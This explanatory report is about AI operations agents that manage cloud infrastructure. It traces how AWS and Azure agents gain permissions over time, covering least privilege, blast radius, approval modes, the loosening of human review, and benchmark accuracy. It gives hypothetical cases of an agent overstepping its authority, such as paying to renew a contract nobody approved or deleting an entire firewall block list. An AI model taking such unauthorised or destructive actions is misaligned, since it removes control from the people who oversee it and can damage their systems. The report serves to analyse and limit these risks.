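# How AI Tools Gain Authority over Computer Infrastructure, and How to Limit the Damage of Their Mistakes

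## What operations agents do and what authority they hold

An operations agent is an AI system that chooses and uses tools to investigate or change running computer systems. Companies give these agents work that engineers used to do by hand, such as reading alerts, finding the cause of a failure, releasing new software, and changing settings at a cloud provider (a firm that rents out computers, storage and networks). Most agents use a large language model, the kind of AI that runs chatbots, connected to the company's own systems. An agent's operational authority is everything it can in practice read, change, delete or cause others to do through those connections. Attackers may try to turn that authority against the company, but the more ordinary danger is that an authorized agent misreads the situation and changes the wrong thing.

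### One alert, from alarm to repair

Suppose an online shop runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and uses a firewall to filter its servers' outgoing traffic. An engineer adds a web domain to the firewall's block list, but the shop's payment software needs that domain, so payments start to fail. AWS uses a domain block list as one of three worked examples for its DevOps Agent, and Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes what happens next.

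The process starts with monitoring software, which collects measurements and logs (programs' running records of what they do) and raises an alarm when a number crosses a threshold that a person set, perhaps months earlier. The alarm goes to a notification service, which starts a short script. The script looks up the agent's address and a secret key, signs the alarm message with the key, and sends it to the agent. These are the only steps it can perform, and it performs them in the same order for every alarm.

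Once the agent receives the message, it chooses what to read next based on what it has just read, rather than following a fixed sequence. It can read the firewall's logs and rules, network traffic records, routing tables, and AWS's history of recent changes to the account. If the company has also connected its deployment pipeline (the programs that test new code and install it on the running machines), the agent can check whether the failure coincided with a recent release. It then proposes a probable cause and a repair plan, which an engineer reviews.

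That review matters because an agent can misidentify the cause of a problem. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk drawn from his work as a reliability engineer at the AI company Anthropic, Palcuie (2026) rated language models as superb at reading logs but still weak at telling causation from correlation. In the shop's case, a software release might have gone out ten minutes before the block-list edit. Either change could then explain the timing of the problem, but rolling back the release wouldn't fix it.

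Then someone has to take the domain off the list and check that payments work again. Products differ on who does this. The software firm Digitate sells agents that diagnose a fault, act once they have approval and then verify the result, according to Help Net Security's *Digitate adds AI agents for patch planning, service desks, and SAP operations* (2026). AWS's agent can also make changes, but the product's change log, *What's new*, lists that ability as off by default.

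An engineer can make the repair by clicking through the provider's console (its management website), typing commands, writing a program, or editing a file that describes the infrastructure the company wants, after which a tool changes the infrastructure to match. This last method is called "infrastructure as code". *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) points out that all four methods use the provider's application programming interfaces (APIs), which are the requests that its computers accept from other programs. An agent with the right credential can therefore send the same requests as the console without using the console itself.

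### What a person, a script and an agent each decide

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent might handle the same problem. During invoice processing, it emerges that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. An employee recognises that renewing it would be a new commitment and asks a superior. Conventional software stops because renewals fall outside its rules. An agent may infer that the renewal would help it process the invoices, and try to pay. The vendor and the amount might both be within its limits, but nobody authorised it to sign a contract.

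The same contrast holds when a firewall breaks at two in the morning. A script stops when it meets an unfamiliar error, which is annoying but keeps it from doing further damage. A person improvises, but slowly, and can phone a colleague when the job starts to look like someone else's. An agent improvises at software speed. Companies buy agents for this ability, since most of the incidents that wake an engineer are ones nobody had written a rule for, but they can't count on the improvisation always being useful.

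### Identity, credential, role

Before a cloud provider carries out a request, its software must check who is making the request and whether they are allowed to make it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, calls the party that receives permissions a "principal"; "identity" is now the more common term. An identity can belong to a person or a program, which proves it with a credential, such as a password, a key or a token that expires after an hour. This proof is called authentication. Granting access is a separate step, called authorisation.

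Cloud providers usually group permissions into named roles that a person or program can take on in a cloud account. A "network administrator" role, for example, might include the right to view and edit every firewall rule. A standing permission is one that an identity holds all the time, whether or not the current task needs it. An agent typically takes on a role that the customer has set up, and the provider then treats its requests like those of anyone else in that role.

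Within a role, the most important distinction is between reading and changing a system. Cloud APIs separate the two by request type. Yang and colleagues explain that "get" requests fetch data, while "post", "put" and "delete" requests create, update and destroy. Reading can still do harm, because logs can contain customer data and a disclosure can't be undone. But an agent that only reads leaves the system unchanged, even if it misdiagnoses a problem.

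Changes can be larger than they look. In one task, Yang and colleagues asked their test agents to switch a virtual machine (a simulated computer that a customer rents) from the "standard" type to the "spot" type. This means editing a single attribute in an infrastructure-as-code file, but the tool that applies the edit destroys the machine and builds a new one.

### Why a valid permission is not an authorisation

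Suppose the agent in the failed-payments example has a role that lets it edit firewall rules, and an engineer has told it to get payments working. It could remove one domain from the block list. It could also delete the whole list, which would restore payments too but open a path to every site the company had meant to block. The provider would accept either request, because an ordinary permission check tests whether the credential is genuine and the role covers that action on that firewall, not whether the action fits the engineer's purpose.

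A log of successful requests is therefore proof that the agent was able to do what it did, but not that anyone had asked for it. OpenAI states, "A runtime credential is not task authority", and adds that connecting an agent to a tool does not authorise every function the tool has.

Human administrators, too, have always held permissions far beyond what the task at hand requires, and companies have relied on their judgement not to misuse them. A network engineer who could delete the block list generally knows not to. Agents differ in how far a company can rely on their judgement and in how many of their requests can go through before anyone checks them.

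### Reach, blast radius and maximum completed effect

OpenAI's guide offers three measures for assessing an agent before deployment. Reach, which the guide calls "reachable surface", is all the systems, data and actions an agent can get to, directly or through other identities and tools. Blast radius is the harm that one mistake or compromise can still cause with enforced controls in place. Maximum completed effect is the most consequential result the agent can produce before another independent decision is required. OpenAI sells agents, and its guide is advice, not a standard, but the terms apply to anyone's agents.

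Suppose a company has ten web servers, a customer database and nightly backups of that database. It sets up an agent to restart web servers that hang. To save time, the team copies the role of an old clean-up script, so the agent can read every log, restart any of the ten servers and delete any disk, including those that hold the live database and its backups.

The company then adds two controls, which the cloud provider enforces. Nobody can delete a backup for thirty days, and any other deletion goes through an approval step, where an action waits for a person or an independent system to allow it. The backups are now outside the blast radius. On a cautious reading, the live database is still inside it, because a tired engineer may approve a bad request. The company would then rebuild from last night's copy and lose up to a day of orders. Without approval, the worst change the agent can make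 is to restart all ten servers at once and take the site down for a few minutes. That outage is the maximum completed effect, unless the logs hold customer records that the agent can also send somewhere, in which case the leak is probably worse. OpenAI similarly notes that when an agent drafts replies to customers, approval before sending does not undo what the agent has already read.

As that last complication suggests, these are judgements rather than quantities, since someone has to rank an outage against a leak. Reach is also hard to list in full. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated this by asking whether a user named O'Hara could access a certain file. The answer depends on O'Hara's permissions for the file, whether O'Hara can change those permissions, whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. Tools lengthen the list in a similar way. AWS explains that when a customer connects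 Grafana, a program that draws dashboards from many databases, to DevOps Agent, the agent gets access to every data source behind that Grafana installation. The customer has approved one connection and may not remember all the data sources it includes.

### Least privilege

The obvious fix in the web-server example is to remove the role's permission to delete disks. An agent that restarts servers never needs that permission, and without it the agent can't delete the database or the backups, even if the lock fails and the approver isn't paying attention.

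The principle of least privilege is to give an identity only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. The classic wording comes from Saltzer and Schroeder, who listed it among eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. They wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit "the damage that can result from an accident or error", rather than to stop attackers, which makes the principle a good fit for operations agents. They added that it leaves investigators fewer programs to audit when a question of misuse comes up. They made only a modest claim for the eight principles, which they thought served best as warnings.

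The principle of least privilege is hard to apply to agents that choose their steps as they go. An engineer can work out which permissions a fixed script needs by reading it, but an agent may need the route tables for tonight's investigation and the database settings for tomorrow's. If the team grants too little, the agent stalls halfway through an incident, but granting enough for every case the team can imagine leaves the agent with standing permissions it rarely uses.

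### Three ways authority concentrates

Authority can pile up in different places, and a company that clears one pile may be adding to another.

A single agent can accumulate authority over many operations. AWS's change log describes one product that reviews software releases, tests them, investigates incidents and proposes repairs. PagerDuty, which sells incident-handling software, has moved in the same direction with a new agent called Paige and a console that gathers a team's measurements, workflows and scripts. A company executive promoted the result as "One single repository, one single system of action" in ITPro's *‘This is a massive change’*. This is convenient for customers, but it also combines permissions. An agent that can only read confidential records or only send messages outside the company is fairly easy to contain, but an agent that can do both can leak the records.

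Several agents can also share one identity. Saltzer and Schroeder called the principal "the unit of accountability", but if five agents use one login, the log records only that login, and nobody can easily tell which agent deleted the disk. Each agent also holds every permission that any of the others needs, and revoking the login to stop one agent stops all five. OpenAI advises against shared credentials for agents, and AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent* tells customers never to share roles between production (live) systems and those used for development and testing. In December 2026, AWS announced a service that gives every agent and sub-agent its own identity. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026) covered the launch alongside a survey by the training institute SANS, in which 76% of organisations reported sharp growth in "non-human identities", a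 term that covers the logins of all kinds of programs, not only agents.

Finally, many organisations can depend on one supplier. Even if each uses narrow roles and separate identities, a faulty update to the supplier's agent could reach all of them in the same hour. The pull towards a few suppliers is strong. InfoQ (2025) surveyed the rivals to AWS's agent and credited AWS with a structural advantage because of its deep integration into the cloud control plane, the layer through which customers create, change and remove what they rent. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "least common mechanism" is to minimise the machinery that all users depend on. They preferred to provide a function as a library, so that users who distrusted it could replace it and avoid its mistakes. A customer whose cloud provider also supplies the agent will find that substitution harder.

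### How common these agents are at the end of 2026

Companies can now buy operations agents from several vendors. Microsoft already offered its Azure SRE Agent (short for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services running) when AWS previewed DevOps Agent in December 2025, according to The Hans India's *AWS Unveils DevOps Agent* (2025). AWS (2026) made its agent generally available in March and released a successor, AWS Ops Agent, in December, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026). Smaller firms also sell them. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released Devin Oncall in October, and Honeycomb (2026), which sells monitoring software, opened its own agents to all customers on 1 December.

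Product launches reveal little about how many companies let an agent change a live system, and the success rates in the announcements come from the sellers. AWS names some customers, including Western Governors University, which used the agent on a production fault, and T-Mobile, which was still piloting it in the spring. In June 2026, Katie Norton, an analyst at the research firm IDC, said in TechTarget's *AWS AI Agents hone DevSecOps chops amid GitHub troubles* that agents which carry a problem from detection to fix were "probably in the early adopter/early majority stage" across vendors. She was discussing tools that repair security flaws, which are a related market, so her estimate is only a rough guide to this one.

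The products on sale also differ a good deal in how much authority they require. New Relic's agent for Kubernetes (software that runs applications across many machines), in public preview since November, writes the code for a repair and leaves engineers to review and run it, DQ Channels reported. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says that at one customer, Cognition's agent is the first to handle most engineering alerts and often fixes medium-severity problems before paging anyone. NeuBird, a start-up, goes further by making its agent the incident commander, a role normally held by the person who directs the response to an outage. The agent calls in people when it needs their judgement. NeuBird's president said in an interview that the agent can build a security patch and help roll it out within seconds, under whatever approvals the customer has set (Stevens,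 2026, *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*).

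## How an agent's permissions grow

AWS and Microsoft both advise customers setting up an operations agent to begin by narrowly limiting what it may read and change. The agent's permissions can still grow later without anyone deciding to give it broad authority. It can gain permissions from the engineer who runs it, an update by its supplier, an administrator who wants a stalled task to finish, or a tool or account that someone connects.

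### Running under an engineer's login

The quickest way to get an agent working is to run it under an existing login. Suppose an engineer at the online shop has rights over the firewall, the customer database and the backups, because she has worked on all of them over the years. She starts an agent on her own machine to find out why a web server is slow. The agent uses the same credentials as her other command-line tools, so it can also delete the database. She never granted it that permission, and the cloud provider can't tell the agent's requests from hers.

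Kiro CLI, Amazon's command-line agent, works through an AWS "profile", a saved setting that points to a role. Classmethod's *Safe AWS operations with AI*, a guide from a Japanese cloud consultancy, recommends giving Kiro a read-only profile and switching to a stronger one only when a task needs it. The guide compares this to sudo, the Unix command that lets a user run a single command with an administrator's rights. Kiro's own settings can also restrict its tools, but the guide prefers separate profiles because AWS enforces them whatever the language model does. (Kiro's part in an incident at Amazon comes up with the other documented failures.)

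Azure SRE Agent has its own identity, but it can use a person's permissions for a single action. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* gives the example of a user who asks the agent to scale up an application when the agent has only read access. The agent asks for authorisation, which only someone with the product's administrator role can give, and then makes the change with that administrator's permissions. This is much safer than a shared login because the agent returns to its own identity after the action.

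### Updates from the supplier

Cloud providers write ready-made lists of permissions, called managed policies, which customers attach to their roles. AWS says that customers can't edit its managed policies, and that when it updates one, the change applies to every identity that has it. AWS usually updates them when it launches a service or adds new API operations. It warns that a managed policy may grant more than a particular customer needs, because AWS writes it for all customers.

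Once the customer has chosen to attach the policy, AWS therefore decides any later changes to its permissions. AWS could use the same mechanism to withdraw a permission from every customer at once.

Replacing a whole policy takes more work than adding permissions to it. During its public preview, AWS DevOps Agent used a policy named AIOpsAssistantPolicy. In the winter of 2025–26, AWS centrally added permissions to that policy, including some to read details of encryption keys, according to AWS's *Amazon managed (predefined) policies for CloudWatch*. When the product left preview in March, AWS introduced a new policy to replace it. AWS's *Migrating from public preview to general availability* told customers to open the agent's role, remove the old policy and attach the new one, then repeat this in every other account they had connected.

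### Unblocking a stalled task

An agent that lacks a permission usually produces an error, which gives somebody a reason to fix it. *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026* (Takayama, 2026), a post by an engineer on Classmethod's blog, describes one such case. In June, Takayama asked AWS's agent to count the events in a log using Athena, a service that runs queries on stored files. The attempt failed because the agent couldn't read Glue, the catalogue in which Athena looks up its tables. AWS then added 16 Glue permissions to the agent's default policy, in updates on 26 June and 2 July.

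Takayama tried again at the end of July. This time the query ran for about 68 seconds and scanned 6.25 gigabytes, but it failed at the last step because the agent had no permission to write the result to storage. He looked forward to the next update, though he doubted that AWS would add a write permission.

For the test, Takayama had also attached AdministratorAccess, a policy that gives full control of an AWS account. It didn't help, because AWS places its own limits on the agent. But people naturally try this when they want to find out what is blocking a task, and a busy team could easily leave the policy attached afterward.

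Some products turn a missing permission into a formal request. AWS DevOps Agent can review a software release before it goes out, and AWS lists "Request Permissions" as one of the review's five possible recommendations. Requesting access is better than letting the agent guess, but the request goes to someone who is waiting to release software.

### New connectors and accounts

An agent's access also grows when someone connects it to more systems. AWS DevOps Agent works within an "Agent Space", which defines the cloud accounts and outside tools it can use. An administrator can add more AWS accounts to a space, which AWS presents as the way to investigate applications that span several accounts. This requires administrative access to the new account, so the step is at least deliberate.

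Connecting tools has become easier. Many connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for outside programs to offer tools to an AI agent. In May 2026, AWS raised the number of MCP tools that one space can hold from 40 to 500. Since June, the agent has been able to start using a newly connected tool mid-conversation, within about 30 seconds. In August, AWS stopped requiring a dedicated role for connecting certain MCP servers (the programs that provide the tools). The agent can now sign its requests to those servers with the role it already uses in the customer's account.

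Another change lets customers connect several copies of the same service to one Agent Space. A company with separate GitHub organisations for testing and production, for example, no longer needs a separate space for each. This saves work, but AWS describes the Agent Space as the product's primary security boundary, so merging two spaces removes the boundary between them.

An agent can gain access to more resources even when nobody changes its settings. In Azure, customers put related resources into a "resource group". Microsoft notes that an agent with the Contributor role on a group can manage everything in it. If another team, perhaps unaware of the agent, later moves a database into that group, the agent can manage the database too.

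### Why removals fall behind

When a missing permission causes an error, an engineer is already looking at the problem. The error message often shows which action the provider refused, and the fix may take only a minute.

An unused permission produces no message. To find it, someone has to list what the role allows, compare the list with months of logs, and judge whether the agent might need the permission for a failure that hasn't happened yet. Removing a permission the agent needs stalls the next investigation, and whoever removed it may get the blame, while leaving an unused one in place causes no trouble on most days.

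Suppose an agent gets stuck twice a month, its team adds one permission each time, and half of those permissions are for problems that never come back. After a year the agent has 24 extra permissions, 12 of which it no longer needs. Those 12 haven't caused any errors, so the team won't notice them unless it looks for them, and the number will keep rising by one a month.

A missing permission doesn't always produce an error message. During the preview, AWS warned that an agent with too little access might fail to identify a root cause in infrastructure outside its boundaries. The team would then see an incomplete or mistaken diagnosis, which also encourages it to give the agent more access. AWS recommended reviewing the agent's policies periodically to check that they still met the customer's security requirements. That's sensible advice, but a busy team can postpone a periodic review more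 easily than it can leave a task blocked during an outage.

### AWS DevOps Agent's read policy, March to November 2026

AWS DevOps Agent is a useful case study because AWS lets customers retrieve old versions of its managed policies, and Takayama has compared them. AIDevOpsAgentAccessPolicy, which sets what the agent can read by default, went through nine versions in 14 weeks.

| Version | Date (2026) | Main changes |
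|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 March | First version |
| 2 | 23 April | Wider access to database performance data; list of service quotas |
| 3 | 7 May | All "Get" actions for cost data |
| 4 | 11 May | No change |
| 5 | 1 June | Security findings; details of what a service problem affects |
| 6 | 6 June | More of the agent's own files; all "Get" actions for resilience data |
| 7 | 24 June | Threat and vulnerability findings, log events, budgets, lists of users; write actions moved to a separate statement |
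| 8 | 26 June | Certificates, cost reports, AI model information, server capacity, 14 Glue actions |
| 9 | 2 July | Nine Direct Connect actions, two more Glue actions, some storage settings |

Takayama found that AWS removed nothing between versions 7 and 9, and he mentions no outright removals in his notes on the earlier updates. Versions 7 and 9 are only eight days apart, so comparing them gives limited evidence of a trend.

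Several updates replaced named permissions with a wildcard, which covers every action whose name starts with a given prefix. Version 3, for instance, replaced two named permissions with all "Get" actions in the service that handles cost data. If AWS later adds another "Get" action to that service, the agent's permissions will grow without a tenth version of the policy.

Customers can also grant the agent optional permissions from a list that AWS maintains. Between 25 June and 31 July, that list grew from five services to eight. AWS added CloudWatch Logs, the database service DynamoDB, support cases, and Systems Manager, which holds settings that applications use. It removed Direct Connect because it had made that service part of the default permissions.

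Direct Connect provides private network links between a company's premises and AWS. In June the optional list included five actions for reading information about those links. Version 9 then gave nine such actions to every agent that used the managed policy. If a customer had turned down the five on 25 June, its agent would still have received all nine a week later, unless the customer had written its own policy. The added risk is probably small because the actions only describe network connections, but the next permission to move from optional to default might matter more.

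On 5 August, AWS extended the optional permissions from the eight listed services to everything in ReadOnlyAccess, its general policy for reading across its services. The extension also covered three other actions, which start Athena queries, stop them, and decrypt data. Customers still have to add these permissions themselves.

It's unclear whether AWS has changed the default policy since July. Neither its release notes, which run to 29 October, nor its *Document history* (2026), which runs to 11 November, lists a tenth version. But both also omit versions 8 and 9, so a later version could be missing too. The October entry in the release notes announces an update to another managed policy, the one for people who use the agent's web application. AWS added two permissions to it and told customers they didn't need to change anything to receive them.

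AWS also tightened some rules over the same period. Since 10 August, administrators have needed an extra permission to connect another AWS account. Since 10 September, anyone viewing or editing a space's connections has needed rights over the space itself. These changes restrict who can widen the agent's access but don't change the agent's own permissions.

The policy history is good evidence that a supplier can expand what an agent reads in small steps without needing customers' approval. It doesn't show that the additions were unnecessary, and some of them helped Takayama's query get further. It also doesn't link any of them to harm, and a new product may grow faster in its first months than it will later.

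### The role for making changes

Versions 8 and 9 added only read permissions. In June, AWS still said the agent could not change resources, except to open tickets and support cases, and listed this limit as one of its safeguards against prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in data the agent reads). On 25 August, AWS introduced "directed actions", which let the agent create and modify resources when a user asks it to. To turn this on, a customer must register a second role for the agent and then change a setting.

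AWS supplies a managed policy for that second role, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026). Most policies list the actions they allow, but this one allows every action on every resource in the account, except in nine services that deal with accounts, identities, logins and the sharing of resources between accounts. It also allows eight named actions from those nine services, mostly for looking up information such as the account's roles.

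As written, this policy could allow an agent to delete the customer database, empty the storage that holds the backups, or switch off CloudTrail, the service that records activity in the account. The policy will also cover any new service AWS launches, unless AWS adds it to the exceptions.

The policy's first version, which AWS created on 23 June, was far narrower. It listed ten actions, such as modifying a database server, updating an alarm and changing a function's configuration. AWS replaced it on 19 August, six days before announcing directed actions. The two versions show that AWS considered a much shorter list before choosing a very long one. Because the replacement came before the announcement, it isn't an example of an agent already at work going from ten permitted actions to nearly all actions.

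Customers who let AWS create the role get the broad version, as Takayama (2026) found in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. He thought the role rather broad, given how carefully the agent's read access was limited. AWS's documentation, which he quotes, describes the role as a ceiling on what the agent can ever do and adds, "It is not a standing grant." An operator has to approve each action, and the agent then receives temporary credentials for that action alone. AWS also keeps a list of supported actions, and the agent will not perform some operations, including deletions, even if an operator approves them.

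Takayama's test supports this, at least for one account. He broke a database connection by deleting a firewall rule. The agent found the cause and drew up a plan to restore the rule, but couldn't carry it out because the action wasn't on AWS's list of supported actions, even though the role allowed it. He then tested a missing network route. Adding a route was on the list, so he approved the fix, the agent added the route, and the application recovered.

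AWS is right that the agent doesn't work with the role's full permissions. But the role always holds them, so they are standing permissions in the ordinary sense, and software that AWS runs keeps the agent from using them all. AWS can also add to its list of supported actions. A customer with the broad role will already have allowed any new action, so the only remaining check is whoever approves it. A customer with its own narrow role can still block the action, because both the role and the temporary credentials must allow it. AWS does advise customers to limit the role to the actions they want the agent to take, but the ready-made policy doesn't do this for them.

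### Azure's levels and scopes

Azure SRE Agent customers instead choose one of two permission levels when they create an agent. A "Reader" agent can view resources, logs and measurements in the resource groups assigned to it. A "Privileged" agent also gets roles for changing the types of resource it detects in those groups. If a group contains Azure Container Apps, for example, the agent gets the Contributor role for them. A separate setting, the run mode, controls whether the agent waits for approval before acting.

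The name "Reader" is slightly misleading, because Microsoft gives every agent, at either level, the Monitoring Contributor role across the whole subscription, the larger container that holds a customer's resource groups. The role lets an agent acknowledge and close alerts and update monitoring settings. An agent that handles alerts has to be able to close them, but a Reader agent that misjudges a problem could close a genuine alert, possibly one from a resource group that it can't otherwise see.

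Microsoft describes three scopes for an agent's write access. It tells customers to start with the narrowest, a single resource. It recommends the resource group for production workloads, and the whole subscription only for development and testing. Its advice on read access is looser, and it suggests covering the entire subscription when an agent needs to see many resource groups.

Microsoft's *Manage Agent Permissions and Resources* presents widening an agent's access as a series of routine steps. Customers add resource groups, raise the permission level to Privileged once they "trust the agent's behavior", and can then let the agent read everything in the subscription. The guide doesn't specify how much evidence justifies that trust, or when a customer should return the agent to Reader.

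An administrator can return a group to a lower level at any time. But Microsoft's permissions page warns that customers can't remove individual permissions, only entire resource groups. A customer who wants to remove just one permission may therefore have to choose between a lower level, which removes much more, and leaving the permissions as they are. That gives administrators another reason to put off removals. The page does explain how to grant an agent one more role, and says that the agent's existing roles apply automatically to any group the customer adds.

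AWS's ready-made write role covers almost the whole account, but the agent receives only a small part of that access at a time. A Privileged agent on Azure holds its permissions continuously, but mostly within resource groups the customer chose. AWS's design is tighter as long as the software that issues the temporary credentials works properly. If that software made a mistake, nothing in the ready-made role would confine the damage to one application. Azure's resource groups set a boundary that holds even if the agent's software gets a request wrong.

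The suppliers also differ on whether to let an agent grant permissions. AWS's write role gives no access to its identity service, except to list roles. Microsoft's examples of commands its agent can run include the one that assigns roles, but it works only if the agent's identity, or the administrator whose permissions the agent borrows, has the right to assign them.

### Measuring the excess

A company can estimate how much of an agent's access goes unused by comparing the actions its role allows with the actions recorded in the logs. If the role allows 200 actions and the agent used 30 of them in the past 90 days, 85% went unused.

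AWS and Microsoft list the permissions that their agents can receive, but the documents discussed above give no usage figures from which to calculate a rate for either product. The SANS survey on non-human identities doesn't provide a rate either, because it reported growth in the number of logins, not in what each login could do.

Even a good measurement would need careful interpretation. The percentage depends on how the company counts wildcards, since one line in a policy can cover dozens of actions. Some unused permissions are also worth keeping. An agent may go a year without reading backup settings, then need to read them when a backup fails. A permission the agent uses every day can still be too broad if it covers every database in the account and the agent only works on one.

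AWS's write role includes rights to delete servers, storage buckets and database tables, but the agent refuses to delete them even with an operator's approval. AWS could apparently remove those rights from the policy without disabling anything the agent does.

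## How human checking shrinks as trust grows

When an agent has more permissions than its task needs, the person who approves its requests may be the last check on a bad request. Companies tend to loosen that check in steps as they get used to the agent. They have decent reasons, since approvals delay repairs and reviewers often stop reading the requests. But a few weeks without problems are weak evidence that an agent is safe, especially for actions it has rarely tried.

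### From suggestion to action without review

At the online shop whose payments failed because of the firewall's block list, the agent might start by suggesting that an engineer unblock the domain, and she makes the change herself. A few months later, the agent prepares changes like this and waits for her to approve them. Then she lets it make changes without her approval and reads a list of them every morning. Eventually she stops reading the list and finds out about a bad change only when something breaks.

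When people check an AI agent's changes less often, its mistakes have more time to do harm. An engineer who approves every change can stop a wrong one before it takes effect. If she instead reviews changes at nine each morning, a wrong edit made at six the evening before stays in place for fifteen hours. The agent can also change more before anyone steps in, since it could make a hundred edits overnight.

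Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, describes going through this process in three stages. In the last quarter of 2024, its operators handled every support ticket, and the AI attached a suggested response based on standard procedures or past tickets. In the third quarter of 2025, an agent began to respond first to low-risk, predictable requests, and a person stepped in when the agent's confidence score was low. From early 2026, agents also took on less predictable events. They planned a fix, wrote the code, tested it in an isolated environment and closed the ticket, while people oversaw the workflow.

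In September 2026, the company decided to move all its triage agents, which sort incoming problems, to "decision models", fast, specialised models that classify a request instead of writing text about it. The system now either repairs a problem automatically or escalates it, and people no longer intervene in individual tasks. Thoughtworks calls this "no-human operations" and reached it in just under two years.

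As early as 2025, Thoughtworks began to ask whether reviewers were still examining the agent's output or simply approving it. It then delegated more work to the agent anyway, which it attributes to better models and lower costs. Because Thoughtworks doesn't publish an error rate for any stage, its account shows how fast one firm delegated the work but not whether it was right to do so.

Most companies have probably been slower to reduce human checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in 26 fields. Of these systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

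### Azure SRE Agent's changing defaults

Microsoft's product has moved in the same direction through its default settings, which busy administrators may never change. In July 2025, Microsoft required a customer's approval for any action the agent took. By October, Microsoft was advertising that the agent could resolve incidents on its own by following a team's runbooks, the written procedures for handling known faults.

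The agent now has two run modes. In Review mode it proposes a change, and an administrator clicks "Approve" or "Deny". In Autonomous mode it makes the change at once and reports it afterwards. Customers choose a mode for each scheduled task and for each "response plan", a rule that sets which alerts the agent handles.

In March 2026, Microsoft's *Run modes* listed Review as the default for response plans. By June, Microsoft had changed that default to Autonomous. In November, Microsoft's setup guide *Automate Incident Response* still listed Autonomous as the default but told readers to select Review. Scheduled tasks defaulted to Autonomous throughout.

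Microsoft's documentation confusingly also calls Review "the default mode", referring to a separate setting for the whole agent. In March, no response plan could be Autonomous while the agent was set to Review. By June, the agent's setting applied only to plans and tasks without a mode of their own. An administrator who leaves the agent on Review can therefore no longer rely on that setting to restrain a new response plan.

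Review mode also leaves some actions unreviewed. Microsoft shows the Approve and Deny buttons only for operations on Azure infrastructure. Unless the customer adds separate controls, the agent can send an email, post to a chat channel or query an outside data source without approval. It could therefore email customer data to the wrong person before anyone had a chance to stop it.

Microsoft gives conflicting advice on which mode suits a serious incident. Its page on run modes recommends Review for production incidents, but *Incident response plans* suggests Autonomous for the highest-priority ("P1") outages and Review for milder ones. One of the plans page's examples puts a P1 fault on a production database in Autonomous mode. In a product demonstration, Microsoft staff deliberately broke a password that an application needed, then let the agent handle a "Sev1" alert without approval.

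Both recommendations make some sense. A severe outage costs the most per minute, so waiting for a person is expensive. But engineers are also least sure of the cause then, and a wrong change to the main database could turn an hour of downtime into lost data. The severity of the alert matters less than how often the agent is right about that kind of fault and whether the team could undo its repair.

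Microsoft suggests that customers build trust in the agent by starting in Review mode, watching its recommendations for two to four weeks, and switching a trigger to Autonomous once they consistently approve what the agent proposes. That advice works only if people read what they approve and if a few weeks provide enough cases to learn from.

### The Kiro team's production triage

Amazon's Kiro team leaves more of the decision to people. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, August 2026) describes how the team uses Kiro CLI on the service that carries its customers' requests to various AI models. When an alarm opens a ticket, a dispatcher program starts a separate agent session for it. The agent has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts and can search logs, tickets and code. It also has 107 short playbooks, each for one kind of situation,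 and loads one only when it matches the ticket.

One alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because responses from a model were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It had ruled out several explanations and narrowed the cause to a bug in production or a problem with scaling capacity. The engineer on call read its report, decided what to do and typed a one-sentence instruction.

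For comparison, a two-person team at STCLab used to spend 15 to 20 minutes diagnosing each alert by hand, according to their account published by the foundation that looks after Kubernetes (CNCF, 2026). The systems are different, but the Kiro agent doesn't seem much faster than an engineer who is already at her desk. Its advantage at 2:33 a.m. was that no engineer had to be there.

Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls were reads. The team can require approval for the other 3.1%, and read-only credentials stop the agent from changing the AWS accounts it investigates. The percentage describes the agent's work well but doesn't measure risk, because one bad write can do more damage than a thousand harmless reads.

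The team also stores each human correction and feeds it into every later session. Somarouthu counts hundreds of corrections and thousands of completed runs. These figures don't give an error rate, because engineers correct only the mistakes they notice, and one correction may prevent the same mistake in many later runs. At least once, the software that captured lessons failed by accepting whatever text was pending. A wrong lesson could then cause mistakes in every later session.

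### How often the diagnosis is right

In November 2026, ResolveAI, which sells agents that answer on-call alerts, reported results from running its new model, SRE-1, five times on each of 49 difficult production incidents. Training the model for this work raised the pass rate for a single investigation from 6.9% to 38.8%, so most still failed. ResolveAI says that five SRE-1 investigations combined match the strongest general-purpose model it tested, at lower cost.

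In the same press release, the seller claims "up to 95%" accuracy in finding root causes and says the full product handles up to 80% of paged alerts without escalating to a person. These figures and the lower one for the 49 cases all come from the seller, and they don't necessarily contradict each other. The 49 cases were hard ones, the higher figures describe a complete product on customers' alerts, and "up to" may refer to the best result at a single customer. The 80% figure measures how often the agent didn't ask for help, so it may include alerts the agent got wrong.

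Suppose an agent finds the cause of 95% of ordinary alerts but only 39% of difficult ones. A team that watches it for a month will mostly see ordinary alerts, and will come to trust it as if it were right 95% of the time. The team may have stopped checking its answers by the time the first difficult outage happens.

Independent researchers have started to build better tests. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for using toy programs and checking the result too simply. Each of its own 20 tasks runs a real open-source application on a temporary Kubernetes cluster, introduces a fault and keeps traffic flowing while the agent works. The test then checks whether the system's measurements hold steady and whether the agent made the repair safely, so an agent shouldn't be able to pass by silencing an alarm and breaking something else. *Incident-Arena*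 ranks models by their first-attempt success rate, which is the right measure for an agent that acts alone at night.

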